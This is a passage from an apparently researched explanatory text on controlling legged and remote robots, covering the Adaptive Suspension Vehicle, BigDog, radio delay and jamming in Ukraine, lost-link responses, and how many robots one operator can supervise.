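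The software first plans how the body should move. A laser scanner on top of the cab measures the ground ahead, and the guidance computer turns the readings into a map twice a second. It uses the map to work out how high to carry the body and how much to tilt it on a slope.

Next, the software coordinates the legs by deciding which feet may leave the ground. The vehicle is stable while the point directly below its centre of gravity lies inside the outline formed by the feet bearing weight. Kwak and McGhee (1990), in *Rule-Based Motion Coordination For The Adaptive Suspension Vehicle On Ternary-Type Terrain*, call the shortest distance from that point to the edge of the outline the stability margin. They also calculate how long each leg has before it reaches the end of its travel. A leg that is running out of travel has to step soon, but it can lift only if the remaining feet will keep the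 vehicle stable.

The software then plans a path for each foot. A foot in the air needs a foothold, a route over any obstacle and a gentle landing. A foot on the ground has to stay still while the body moves over it, so relative to the body it must travel backwards. If the body moves at velocity $v$ and turns at rate $\omega$, a supporting foot at position $r$ relative to the body must have velocity $-(v + \omega \times r)$ relative to the body. Because $r$ differs for every foot, every supporting leg moves differently in a turn.

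Finally, each leg's own computer converts the foot's velocity into joint speeds. It uses a Jacobian matrix, as the "fly the gripper" mode does for a bomb-disposal arm:

$$\dot{\theta} = -J^{-1}(v + \omega \times r)$$

The leg computer then measures the speed of each joint and corrects any error.

On uneven ground, controlling the feet by position alone can go wrong. If the map is a few centimetres out, one leg may carry far too much weight while its neighbour hangs in the air. Waldron and Klein, in *Multi-Limbed Locomotion Systems for Space Construction and Maintenance*, describe how the ASV dealt with this by controlling force. The computer compares the body's actual motion with the driver's command and works out the acceleration $a$ needed to correct the difference. The ground must then push on the feet with forces $f_i$ that add up to

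$$\sum_i f_i = m(a - g)$$

where $m$ is the vehicle's mass and $g$ is the downward acceleration due to gravity. The forces must also turn the body by the right amount. That makes six equations in all, three for pushing and three for turning. Three supporting feet have nine force components between them and six feet have 18, so there are many possible solutions. The software picks one in which the legs push against each other as little as possible.

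The driver thus continuously commands three quantities, while the computers control 18 joints, the order of the steps and the position of each foot. The driver also sends commands less often, because one steady push on the joystick can last for many steps, whereas the Walking Truck's driver had to lift and place every foot.

### Two levels of control in one vehicle

The ASV's designers did not expect the computer to cope with all terrain, so they planned six operating modes. *An Experimental Study of an Ultra-Mobile Vehicle for Off-Road Transportation* (McGhee and Waldron, 1983) defined these modes, which the table summarises. The speeds in the table were targets.

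| Mode | Speed | Gait | Operator's controls | Use of terrain scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Stationary | None | All, for checks before setting off | Testing and calibration |
| Precision footing | Very slow | Manual | Switches to select a foot, joystick, body tilt and height | None |
| Close manoeuvring | 1.6 km/h | Free (the computer picks the order of steps) | Joystick, turning radius, body tilt and height | None |
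| Terrain following | 3–5 km/h | Free or a regular pattern | Joystick and turning radius | Body tilt, order of steps and foot lift |
| Cruise | 8 km/h | Tripod (three legs at a time) | Joystick and turning radius | Body tilt and foot lift |
| Dash | 13 km/h | Tripod with longer steps | Joystick and turning radius | Body tilt and foot lift |

Precision footing came closest to driving the vehicle leg by leg. In the version the team tested on the smaller Hexapod, the operator used a keyboard to assign the joystick to any of the six legs, the body's position or its tilt. With a leg selected, pushing the joystick moved the foot forwards, backwards or sideways, and twisting it raised or lowered the foot. The computer worked out the joint movements and kept the other feet in place on the ground. The operator chose which foot to move, where to put it and when to move the body.

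In terrain following, the computer made all those choices and the operator only steered. The same three-axis joystick moved one foot in precision footing and the whole vehicle in terrain following. Switching from precision footing to terrain following changed the choice of footholds from fully manual to fully automatic on the scale of levels of automation, but the operator chose the route in both modes.

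McGhee and Waldron found precision footing effective and fairly easy to learn. A person can therefore drive a walking machine leg by leg, but only slowly, and only if the machine stands safely on its other legs while the person thinks. To get over a large obstacle, the operator moved the front feet, then the middle feet, then the back feet, with at least five legs supporting the machine at all times.

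Crossing a ditch took still more care, because the body had to move forward between steps to keep its weight over the supporting feet. The planned sequence had twelve movements. Kwak and McGhee later wrote software to detect a ditch, run through a fixed sequence and then return to ordinary walking. They tested it only in simulation, where they ignored the mass of the legs and the effects of acceleration.

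The ASV used only part of the plan. By late 1983 the team had some version of four modes working on computers or on the Hexapod, and it put off cruise and dash until the slower modes had been field tested. As late as 1990, nearly all the outdoor experiments had used the simple tripod gait. The vehicle showed that a driver could steer 18 joints with one joystick, but it provided much less evidence that a computer could pick good footholds among rocks and holes, which had been a main reason for building legs.

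### Sensors, software and the emergency stop

Once the driver no longer controlled each leg, the vehicle had to sense what the driver used to see and feel. The ASV's laser scanner could scan about 10 metres ahead, with a resolution of about 4 centimetres at that distance. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measured the body's tilt and movement, and the design included force sensors in the legs and proximity sensors on the feet.

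Each sensor limited what the vehicle could do by itself. The scanner covered only 40 degrees to either side of straight ahead, so in terrain following the vehicle couldn't turn sharply or move far sideways without stepping on ground it hadn't mapped. The proximity sensors, which used 40 kHz ultrasound, controlled the height of the Hexapod's feet very accurately over a laboratory floor but were unreliable over coarse gravel. Soil and stones scatter sound if they are about as large as its wavelength or larger, and at 40 kHz the wavelength is a little under 9 millimetres. The team concluded that the sensors were impractical for natural ground and began work on a version with several frequencies.

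The software was large for its time. Kwak and McGhee put it at more than 150,000 lines, running on a network that included eight single-board computers. *Controlling the Adaptive Suspension Vehicle* (Bihari, Walliser and Patterson, 1989) describes a real-time operating system that managed sensing, terrain modelling, motion planning and joint control. The Walking Truck had not needed such software because its driver's nervous system performed these tasks.

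The computer also had to detect when the machine should stop. Safety software on the Hexapod stopped the machine and reported the reason to the operator if a joint was about to reach its limit, two legs were about to collide or the body was about to tip over. For the ASV, the team planned two coordination computers that would monitor each other and could each start an emergency shutdown. Freezing in place is a good response for a machine that keeps enough feet under its centre of gravity, but a machine that balances by constantly moving its feet would fall over.

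### Hydraulics instead of software

Ivan Sutherland found another way to relieve the driver of his six-legged machine, which weighed 1,600 pounds (730 kg) and took its first steps in October 1982. *Summary-Walking Machine Final Report* (Sutherland, 1983) explains that the driver used a stick and two pedals to control four hydraulic pumps, which set how fast the legs moved. A computer opened and closed valves to set their direction. The hydraulic pipes did much of the work of coordinating the legs.

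Hydraulic circuits coordinated the legs in two ways. If one pump feeds two cylinders in parallel, the oil in both is at the same pressure, so they push equally hard. When one leg meets a bump, oil flows to the other until they share the load again. In a series connection, the oil that leaves one cylinder drives the next, so the legs move at the same speed. The computer doesn't have to calculate anything in either case once the valves are set.

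The parallel circuits worked very well. When the machine turned, the front and rear knees had to bend in opposite directions, and the oil flowed where it was needed without intervention. The series circuits did badly because friction added up from one cylinder to the next, and Sutherland said he would abandon them in another design. The parallel circuits also had a dangerous fault. If the valves suddenly connected a raised leg to legs that were bearing weight, the body dropped and the raised foot hit the ground hard. The team called this a "foot stamp" and wrote software to prevent it.

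Three people became reasonably good at driving the machine, but they still had to move raised legs quickly and then slow them just before they landed. The valves took a tenth of a second to respond, which made the ride rough. Sutherland wanted lights to show the driver what each leg was doing and how much weight it was carrying.

The machine shows that a driver can be relieved of coordinating the legs without software doing all of that work. Its hydraulics shared out the load without a program, but changing how they shared it required new plumbing. The ASV's engineers, by contrast, could try a new gait by loading new code.

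Sutherland also disagreed with the ASV's designers about the number of legs. His machine often tipped and hit its underside on the ground when it started or stopped, because six legs kept it from falling only when it moved slowly. He concluded that four legs would be better for a machine of that size, with active balance to keep it upright. Raibert, who was building hopping and running machines at the time, also argued that legged vehicles would need active balance to move as well as animals. In a small, fast robot, the computer has to do this balancing, and a driver can't take it over.

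### BigDog and its successors

BigDog was a four-legged robot about a metre tall that Boston Dynamics, Raibert's company, built in the 2000s with DARPA funding. In *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quadruped Robot*, Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues describe how an operator steered it by radio, set its speed and could tell it to stand, squat, walk, trot or jog. The robot's computer controlled 16 powered joints and kept it balanced.

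BigDog used about 50 sensors. They measured the position of and force at each joint, measured the body's tilt and acceleration, and monitored the engine and hydraulics. One layer of software controlled the joints. The layer above coordinated the legs and regulated the body's speed, height and tilt, leaning the robot forward when it climbed and backward when it descended. BigDog could do this without a map because its joint sensors detected when a foot touched the ground earlier or later than expected.

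BigDog's longest walk covered 10 kilometres in two and a half hours. No one moving 16 joints by hand could plausibly have kept going that long. The Walking Truck's 15 minutes isn't directly comparable, because it describes a driver's endurance rather than a robot's. In limited experiments, software also steered BigDog, which used a laser scanner to follow a person or walked between GPS points. Boston Dynamics later built a larger robot mule, LS3, which the military cancelled.

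Engineers wrote BigDog's rules for balance and posture by hand. In many newer robots, a neural network learns them, usually in simulation. The network receives the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the speed the operator wants, and it outputs a target angle $\theta^*$ for each joint. It earns points for moving at the right speed and loses them for falling or wasting energy. A training program adjusts the network over millions of simulated steps, on slopes and surfaces that keep changing. On the real robot, a simple controller turns each target angle into a motor torque:

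$$\tau = k_p(\theta^* - \theta) - k_d\dot{\theta}$$

The first term pulls the joint towards its target and the second damps the movement. In 2020 a team at ETH Zurich walked a four-legged robot called ANYmal through mud, snow and rubble without cameras or a laser scanner, using a controller trained in simulation.

Learned controllers can handle a wide range of ground that engineers would find hard to describe in rules, but they are harder to inspect. If BigDog leaned too far on a slope, an engineer could look up the posture rule and change it, whereas correcting the same fault in a trained network usually means changing the training, running it again and checking that nothing else has got worse.

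The operator would notice little difference with a learned walking controller, because it typically takes the same three commands as the ASV's joystick (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate). Another program can also supply such commands, as the onboard software does in Tang and colleagues' door-opening robot.

Military quadrupeds use the same division of labour. The Vision 60, made by the US company Ghost Robotics, has patrolled US Air Force bases. It has twelve leg motors, about as many as the Walking Truck had degrees of freedom, but its operator steers it with a handheld controller. China displayed four-legged "robot wolves" at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Some military quadrupeds carry guns, which don't have to fire automatically just because the robot walks automatically.

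### When driving by hand works

People drive many machines with few degrees of freedom very well. A tracked robot needs only two track speeds, which the operator can set with one joystick. Excavator operators control four main movements with two joysticks, often for a whole shift. Driving by hand seems to become too much for an operator somewhere between four and twelve simultaneous movements, but there is no fixed limit.

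One reason is that the Walking Truck's driver couldn't let go of the controls to think. The machine's legs copied the driver's limbs, so the driver couldn't relax an arm without moving a leg. An operator moving a PackBot's arm joint by joint can stop and think, as could an operator controlling the ASV's 18 joints in precision footing.

The other reason is that mistakes grow fast. A small quadcopter drone has only four motors, but nobody flies one by setting each motor's speed by hand, because it would flip over in a moment. A flight computer adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second, while the pilot commands tilt, turning and climb. Even pilots who fly small attack drones "manually" rely on these automatic adjustments.

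Tall machines are easier for a person to balance because they fall more slowly. When a simple upright pendulum of height $h$ leans slightly, the lean grows to nearly three times its size in about $\sqrt{h/g}$ seconds, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. This time is about 0.8 seconds for a 20-foot pendulum that GE built with a moving platform at the top for a person to stand on. Raibert reports that all 86 people who tried it learned to balance it. Sutherland's drivers could almost balance his long, heavy machine on its two middle legs. For a pendulum one metre tall, about the height of BigDog, the time is only 0.3 seconds, which leaves little time for a person to react, and even less if the radio link adds a delay.

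Large walking machines were too hard to drive because the driver had to balance, step, steer and look for footholds all at once, with no chance to rest. Balancing was only part of the difficulty. A tracked robot on firm, level ground only has to be steered, and it stands still when the operator lets go of the controls. An operator who has one robot to drive and clear video with little delay has little to gain from handing the steering to a computer.

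## What happens when the radio link is slow, jammed or lost?

Military operators often can't count on clear video with little delay. Under direct control, the operator needs the link for every steering correction, first to receive video and then to send a command. Under supervisory control, the link only has to carry goals, reports and occasional interventions.

Delay is the time a signal takes to arrive, and bandwidth is how many bits the link can carry each second. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* gives an example of a link with long delay and low bandwidth. A vehicle about 1,500 metres down communicates by sound, which takes one second each way. The link carries 10,000 bits a second, so a coarse picture of 80,000 bits takes another eight seconds to send. The operator sees the picture nine seconds after the camera took it, and the first command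 based on it reaches the vehicle a second later.

Remote drivers on land face delays even over radio. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) trace these delays to the network, data processing, the vehicle's controls and the driver's reactions. The network delay can vary with location, congestion and weather, so a driver can't simply get used to it.

### Metres travelled blind

A vehicle moving at speed $v$ with a total link delay of $\tau$ travels $v\tau$ between when its camera captures an obstacle and when it can receive a command in response. The table leaves out the driver's reaction time and the braking distance.

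| Vehicle | 0.2 s delay | 0.5 s delay | 2 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked robot at 5 km/h | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | 2.8 m |
| Truck at 40 km/h | 2.2 m | 5.6 m | 22 m |
| Aircraft at 160 km/h | 8.9 m | 22 m | 89 m |

Delay also makes people oversteer. A driver who has drifted to the left steers right, sees no change and steers further right. By the time the picture catches up, the vehicle is well over to the right, and the driver makes the same mistake in the other direction. In the simplest model of this, the vehicle is a distance $x$ off course and the driver corrects in proportion to the error on the screen:

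$$\dot{x}(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

Here $k$ is how strongly the driver corrects. The swings keep growing if $k\tau$ is greater than $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. With no delay, a driver with a $k$ of 1 per second removes almost two-thirds of an error in one second. The same driver loses control once the delay passes about 1.6 seconds. Correcting half as strongly doubles the delay the driver can tolerate, but the vehicle then has to go slower to stay on the road.

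### Move and wait

The other remedy is to stop steering continuously. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, ran an early experiment on a simple handling task and concluded that, in some circumstances, they could predict the completion time with a delay from measurements made without one. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted the same effective strategy without being told to. They made a short movement, waited to see the result on the screen, and then made the next one, so they never corrected an error that was already gone.

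The strategy also makes the cost of delay easy to estimate. Leaving out reaction times, a job that takes $t_0$ seconds without delay and needs $n$ waits will take about

$$t \approx t_0 + n\tau$$

A 20-second job with eight waits would therefore take about 48 seconds with a delay of 3.5 seconds.

Ferrell's remote arm could only grip and move in two directions. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested the move-and-wait strategy on an arm with six degrees of freedom. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, Black ran one videotape through two recorders set 26.25 inches apart, the first recording and the second playing back. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. The strategy worked, and completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay added the most time to final positioning,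 where the operator needed many small corrections. In earlier trials, fatigue had been the worst problem on long, complicated jobs.

Blocks, pegs and a tracked robot on level ground stay still while the operator waits, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. Ji and colleagues propose a related "act-and-wait" method for road vehicles, in which an added controller works in bursts to stabilise a vehicle that a remote driver is steering.

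### Showing the operator the present

Verplank proposed a way to steer continuously despite the delay. A computer beside the operator runs a simple model of the vehicle and uses the operator's commands to estimate where the vehicle should be by now. It draws a symbol at that position on the delayed picture. The symbol responds to the joystick at once, so the operator steers the symbol while the real vehicle follows out of sight.

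Verplank tried this "predictor display" on a simulated undersea vehicle with the one-second and eight-second delays described above. The operator had to follow two ridges across rough terrain. Without the symbol, the operator could keep track of a ridge only by moving extremely slowly, and one ridge took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With the symbol, the operator completed the whole course in three minutes, using 23 pictures. When the vehicle sent a picture only on request, instead of every eight seconds, the course took about as long but needed a third to a half as many pictures.

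The simulation had no currents and a very simple vehicle, and Verplank called the results preliminary. A real vehicle's tracks can slip in mud, and the symbol will then move ahead of the vehicle until a new picture or position report corrects it. The symbol also shows only the vehicle's own movement, so even a perfect model of the vehicle won't show someone who steps into the road after the camera takes a picture.

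### Supervision on a good link

Delay makes driving harder, but supervision may also be better without delay. In *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan compared direct control with supervision on a link with no delay, using SUPERMAN, Brooks's nut-removing arm. The tasks were removing a nut, fetching a tool from a rack, returning it, sorting 13 blocks into two buckets, opening or closing a valve, and digging up plastic beads that stood in for soil.

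The operators watched through one or two cameras and used four kinds of manual control. Switches moved the arm in one direction at a time, and a joystick also let them vary its speed. In the other two, they moved a master arm by hand and the remote arm copied it, but only one of these passed back the forces the remote arm met. Under supervisory control, the operator manually steered the gripper to the nut, valve or block and pressed a button, and the computer completed the task. To fetch or return a tool, the operator only had to press the button, because the rack was always in the same place.

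The computer was faster than the switches and the joystick on every task. It was also faster than the master arm without force feedback on tasks that required feeling a force, such as removing the nut. The master arm with force feedback was usually slightly faster than the computer, and for sorting blocks and digging it was faster even without force feedback. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan attribute the computer's slower times to the time it spent on calculations and to its rigid routines, whereas people adapted their movements as they went.

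Supervisory control reduced errors such as collisions and dropped nuts in almost every comparison, but operators sometimes made a new error by pressing the wrong button and sending a block to the wrong bucket. The computer's help saved untrained people the most time. People complained of fatigue and boredom during the manual trials and needed rests, but did the supervised trials back to back. Brooks and Sheridan had not set out to measure this difference and noticed it only afterwards.

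Only seven people took part in the study, and most tasks had three operators. Brooks, who had built the system and had more than 200 hours of practice with remote arms, was the only operator for the valve and digging tasks.

Brooks and Sheridan had also meant to test delay and slow pictures, but the equipment wasn't ready. They argued that either would only make supervision look better compared with manual control. That is probably right, since earlier experiments had found that delay could make manual work take at least four times as long. But delay would also have slowed the supervised jobs in which the operator still had to guide the gripper to the nut by hand. Only the tool-rack jobs, which needed a single button press, would have been almost unaffected.

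### Jamming in Ukraine

A jammer can make a good link useless within seconds by transmitting noise on the frequencies that the robot or its operator uses to receive. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a jammer one kilometre from a drone has the same power as an operator's transmitter ten kilometres away, the jammer's signal is a hundred times stronger at the drone. Both armies in Ukraine have responded by looking for links that are harder to jam and by building machines that depend less on a link.

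The most direct solution is to replace the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Radio jamming has no effect on the fibre, so the pilot keeps full direct control and a clear picture. Brooks and Sheridan discussed fibre-optic cables for undersea vehicles in 1979, and gave the capacity of a fibre as 3 million bits a second, compared with 30,000 for sound. They also warned about the weight and drag of a tether. These also limit the range of a fibre-optic drone, and its fibre can snag or break.

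Fibre-optic drones are one answer to jamming. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) lists them among the things Russia scaled up rapidly once it saw that they worked. Kryzhanivska reported in April 2026 that Ukraine had introduced a universal control station for its own fibre-optic drones. Russia's fibre-optic drones have also given Ukraine more robots to control. According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, they have made roads deep behind the Ukrainian front dangerous, which has increased the need for ground robots to carry supplies.

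Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,500 missions by uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) in January 2026 and 14,000 in May, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*. The number of units using UGVs rose from 117 to 230 in six months.

The Atlantic Council considers ground robots harder to jam than aircraft. One likely reason is that hills and buildings shield them from distant jammers, though such obstacles can also block the operator's signal. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* calls communications a major vulnerability of these robots. It also quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that four out of five fail to reach their destination in some conditions. The officer blamed Russian drones and rough terrain, so a better link alone wouldn't have saved most of them.

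### Driving by satellite

Ukrainian teams have been switching ground robots to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and to LTE mobile-phone networks to get round Russian jamming (Euromaidan Press, *From trenches to dugouts, Ukraine's advanced UGVs execute missions*). *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink* (Amir, 2026) reports the same approach with full-sized military trucks.

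Starlink suits remote driving because its satellites orbit at only about 550 km. Many older communications satellites are about 36,000 km up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up and back down. Sending a picture to the driver and a command back would take about half a second, in which a truck at 40 km/h travels about 5.6 metres. Starlink usually takes less than a tenth of a second for both. According to the Lowy Institute, crews still need backup radios and airborne relays as well as satellite links.

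The owner of a satellite link can also restrict it. On 14 October 2026, Ukraine's military command reported that drones with Starlink terminals were losing their connection above 160 km/h, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says that SpaceX imposed the limits without warning at the White House's request. The 7th Air Assault Corps cancelled some missions. It reported a lower threshold on the first day, according to the headline of NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026). Most ground robots move too slowly for such limits to matter, but a complete cut-off would stop any that had no other link.

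Russian forces have had a similar problem. In late 2025 and January 2026, they struck vehicles and railways chiefly with drones that used Starlink and mesh networks, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. In a mesh network, drones can relay signals for one another, so a message can travel around a jammed area. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, has since reported that Russian Starlink terminals were disabled and that mesh modems spread across Russia's drones.

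### Letting the machine finish

Cables and satellites preserve direct control, while onboard navigation and guidance let the machine continue without it. Jamming often blocks satellite navigation as well as the control link, so the machine may have to work out its position by itself. Motion sensors can track its turns and accelerations, but small errors build up. An aircraft whose heading is wrong by one degree will be about 175 metres off course after ten kilometres. It can correct this by matching camera images of the ground to stored ones, unless darkness, cloud or fresh snow hides the landmarks.

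Guidance software can take over the last part of an attack drone's flight. The operator picks the target while the video still works, and the software keeps steering towards it if the picture breaks up. Because the operator chooses the target, such a drone could count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

However, once the link is lost, the operator can no longer cancel the attack or correct the software if it confuses the target with a similar vehicle nearby. A pilot connected by fibre-optic cable can see such a mistake and turn away, which gives armies a reason to keep steering by hand wherever they can get a link.

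### When nothing gets through

A robot must detect a lost link before it can respond. The control station typically sends a "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, and the robot restarts a timer after each one. If the timer runs out before the next message arrives, the robot treats the link as lost. A short time limit makes the robot react to brief interruptions, but a longer one lets it travel farther before it responds. With a two-second limit, a robot moving at 20 km/h travels about 11 metres.

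Sometimes the link fails in only one direction. If the video freezes but the heartbeat signal still reaches the robot, nothing triggers the robot to stop, and the operator may think it is standing still. A time stamp on each picture would show the operator that the video has frozen. The robot can also stop if the station doesn't confirm that new pictures are arriving.

Brooks and Sheridan suggested that an undersea vehicle should be able to continue its task, stop, or return to the surface if its link or a sensor fails. Designers of ground robots and aircraft have much the same options.

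Stopping is the simplest response to a lost link, and it suits a slow tracked robot. But if the robot stops inside a jammed area or behind a hill, the signal may never come back, and someone has to fetch it. A stopped robot can also block a road or become an easy target. A small quadcopter can hover only until its battery runs down, an aeroplane can't stop in flight, and a balancing legged robot has to keep stepping or lie down. If a robot arm is holding something when it stops, its gripper must either open and drop the object or stay closed and keep squeezing it.

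A robot can instead go back the way it came until the signal returns. This often works when the cause is a hill or a wall, since the robot had a signal a few metres earlier. It works less well if the robot cannot determine its position or something has blocked the path behind it. An aircraft that flies straight home may hit a hill it went round on the way out. It may also lead an enemy to its operator, or return to a place the operator has already left.

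Continuing the mission without a link requires the most from the onboard computer. A supply robot on a familiar track might regain the signal at the far end, but by then its orders may be out of date, for example because the soldiers it is supplying have moved. The risk is greater for armed robots, which is why the 2012 directive bars them from picking new targets without a link.

Many machines combine these responses, for instance by waiting half a minute, backing up and then stopping for good. The operator has to choose the sequence before the machine sets off, when it is hardest to predict where the link will fail.

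### The link a supervisor needs

A supervisor can manage with much less bandwidth than a driver. A command to go to a point, including its coordinates, a speed and an identifying code, fits easily into 200 bits. Verplank's undersea link could send that in a fiftieth of a second, plus the one-second travel time, while a single coarse picture took eight seconds. Sending less data also makes it easier for one operator to share a link among several robots.

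Monitoring a robot takes more bandwidth than giving it orders, but the robot doesn't have to send pictures continuously. It can send one when it needs approval, as in Verplank's request mode. A more recent undersea system, by Phung (2023), shows operators on shore a 3D scene that updates as bandwidth allows. They direct the robot's arm with speech and hand gestures instead of steering it.

Sometimes, though, the supervisor has to drive the robot directly. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), 23 people guided a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one area the experimenters added noise to the robot's laser readings, and in another they distracted the operator with puzzles. When operators could only set destinations, they averaged 484 seconds and 0.61 collisions. With only a joystick, they averaged 430 seconds and 2.43 collisions,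 and when they could switch between the two, 414 seconds and 0.57 collisions. The link had no added delay, so switching to the joystick was always an option. If the link had been too slow for driving, the operators would have had to let the robot navigate using the noisy laser readings.

A stop command needs very little bandwidth, but it has to arrive in time. With a two-second delay, a truck at 40 km/h travels 22 metres after an obstacle appears on its camera before it can respond to the operator's command, whether the operator is supervising the truck or driving it remotely. A supervised truck must therefore use its own sensors to detect anything closer than that and stop without waiting for the operator.

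Delay can also prevent an operator from vetoing an action in time. On Verplank's link, the gripper that closes after five seconds unless the operator cancels would close four seconds before the picture of the chosen grip arrived. The countdown would have to last at least ten seconds, plus the operator's thinking time. If jamming blocks the veto, the robot acts as though the operator had agreed. A safer design starts the countdown only after the station confirms that the picture is on the operator's screen, and cancels the action if the link drops before the countdown ends.

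## How many robots can one person supervise?

An operator who doesn't have to steer a robot continuously can spend the spare time on other robots. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one operator can keep working acceptably at once.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must attend to the robot to bring it back to acceptable performance. Suppose a patrol robot can drive itself for 60 seconds before it needs help, and the operator takes 15 seconds to help it. During those 60 seconds, the operator can help four other robots for 15 seconds each. With the original robot, that makes five:

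$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1 = \frac{60}{15} + 1 = 5$$

A robot under direct control has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one. Designers can raise fan-out by making the robot more autonomous or the controls quicker to use. In this example, either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would give a fan-out of nine.

Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper limit for identical robots whose performance doesn't affect one another's. Both times also depend on the circumstances. Neglect time is shorter in a cluttered street than in an open field, and shorter if the operator demands better performance. A manufacturer can therefore claim a higher fan-out for the same robot by testing it in an open field.

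For a team of different robots, Crandall and colleagues check each one separately. Robot $i$ must be able to look after itself for at least as long as the operator needs to help all the others:

$$NT_i \ge \sum_{j \ne i} IT_j$$

Suppose one operator supervises three robots. An aircraft can go five minutes without help and then needs 10 seconds of it. A bomb-disposal robot can also go five minutes but then needs 30 seconds. A third robot, driving through rubble, can go only 20 seconds and then needs 15. Together they would keep the operator busy only about 55% of the time. But helping the first two can take 40 seconds, twice as long as the robot in the rubble can go without help, so the operator can't always help all three in time.

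### Why robots have to wait

With five identical robots, the operator in the first example spends 15 seconds on each one in every 75-second cycle and has no spare time. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that this works only if the robots need help one at a time and the operator responds at once and always turns to the right robot.

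Real robots sometimes need attention at the same time. The table shows what happens if the times vary randomly around the same averages of 60 and 15 seconds. The figures come from a standard queueing model in which one mechanic looks after several machines and the times are exponentially distributed.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 seconds |
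| 4 | 69% | 12 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 19 seconds |

With five robots, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet a robot that needs help waits 19 seconds on average, because sometimes several robots need help at once and sometimes none do. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator in this example should supervise at most four robots.

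The model also assumes that each robot needs help independently of the others. But a jammer, a gust of wind or a software fault can affect all of them at once. Even if the averages look good, when all five robots need help at the same time, the last one waits a minute.

A robot can also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Once the operator notices, they may still need time to remember where the robot is and what it was doing. Crandall and colleagues point out that the robot's performance can keep falling during this switching time.

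Cummings and Mitchell add a waiting time (WT) to the formula to cover queues and lost awareness. They count switching time as part of the interaction time, because they couldn't measure it separately:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each robot in the first example waits 15 seconds for help, the fan-out drops from five to three, because $60/(15+15) + 1 = 3$.

The waiting time depends on the number of robots, since an operator with only one robot has no queue. A designer therefore has to measure it with a fleet about as large as the one the operator will supervise. Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as a more cautious upper limit rather than a precise prediction.

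In the experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Nine of the 12 had some experience as pilots, but none had operated uncrewed aircraft on real missions. The aircraft flew themselves, and the operator changed their routes when something unexpected happened. Each person did an easier half-hour session with seven such events and a harder one with 13.

Lost awareness accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, and others let an aircraft fly into a danger area. Including the harder session's waiting times in the formula reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning software. The drop was smallest, at 36%, with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

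The exact percentages are uncertain because only three people used each version of the software. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time. The researchers recorded lost awareness whenever an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so they could have counted an operator who was studying the map as unaware. Even so, lost awareness accounted for so much of the waiting that a designer who plans only for queues will probably overestimate the fan-out.

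### Four, five or twelve aircraft

People often say that one operator can control four or five uncrewed aircraft, or as many as 12. Both claims appear in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), which reviewed several earlier studies and took from each the largest number of vehicles one person had controlled effectively. The table gives the main results.

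| Simulated vehicles | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance aircraft | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| The same aircraft with an autopilot | Software, with the operator's approval | Operator | 2 |
| Remotely operated aircraft | Software, with approval or a chance to veto | Software, with approval | 4 |
| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | Software, with approval | Software offers options or asks for approval | 5 |
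| Munitions that search a wide area for targets | Software alone | Software, with approval or a chance to veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software alone | Software, with approval | 12 |

Every study used a simulator in which software kept the vehicles stable. "Effectively" generally meant that an expert observer thought the operator had done acceptably. The reviewers had to estimate the levels of automation afterwards, from studies designed to answer other questions.

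The highest numbers of vehicles per operator come from studies of unusual vehicles. A Tomahawk travels fast and doesn't come back, so an operator can do little with it beyond changing its goal. The study of eight munitions assumed that they could find targets and coordinate which one should attack. No munition in service could do this in 2007. A patrol aircraft that has to search a town, refuel and go out again gives its operator much more to do.

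The review describes a model of the air-defence mission in which fuel use, missed targets and delays counted against performance. One operator did best with two to four aircraft, and performance dropped significantly beyond about five.

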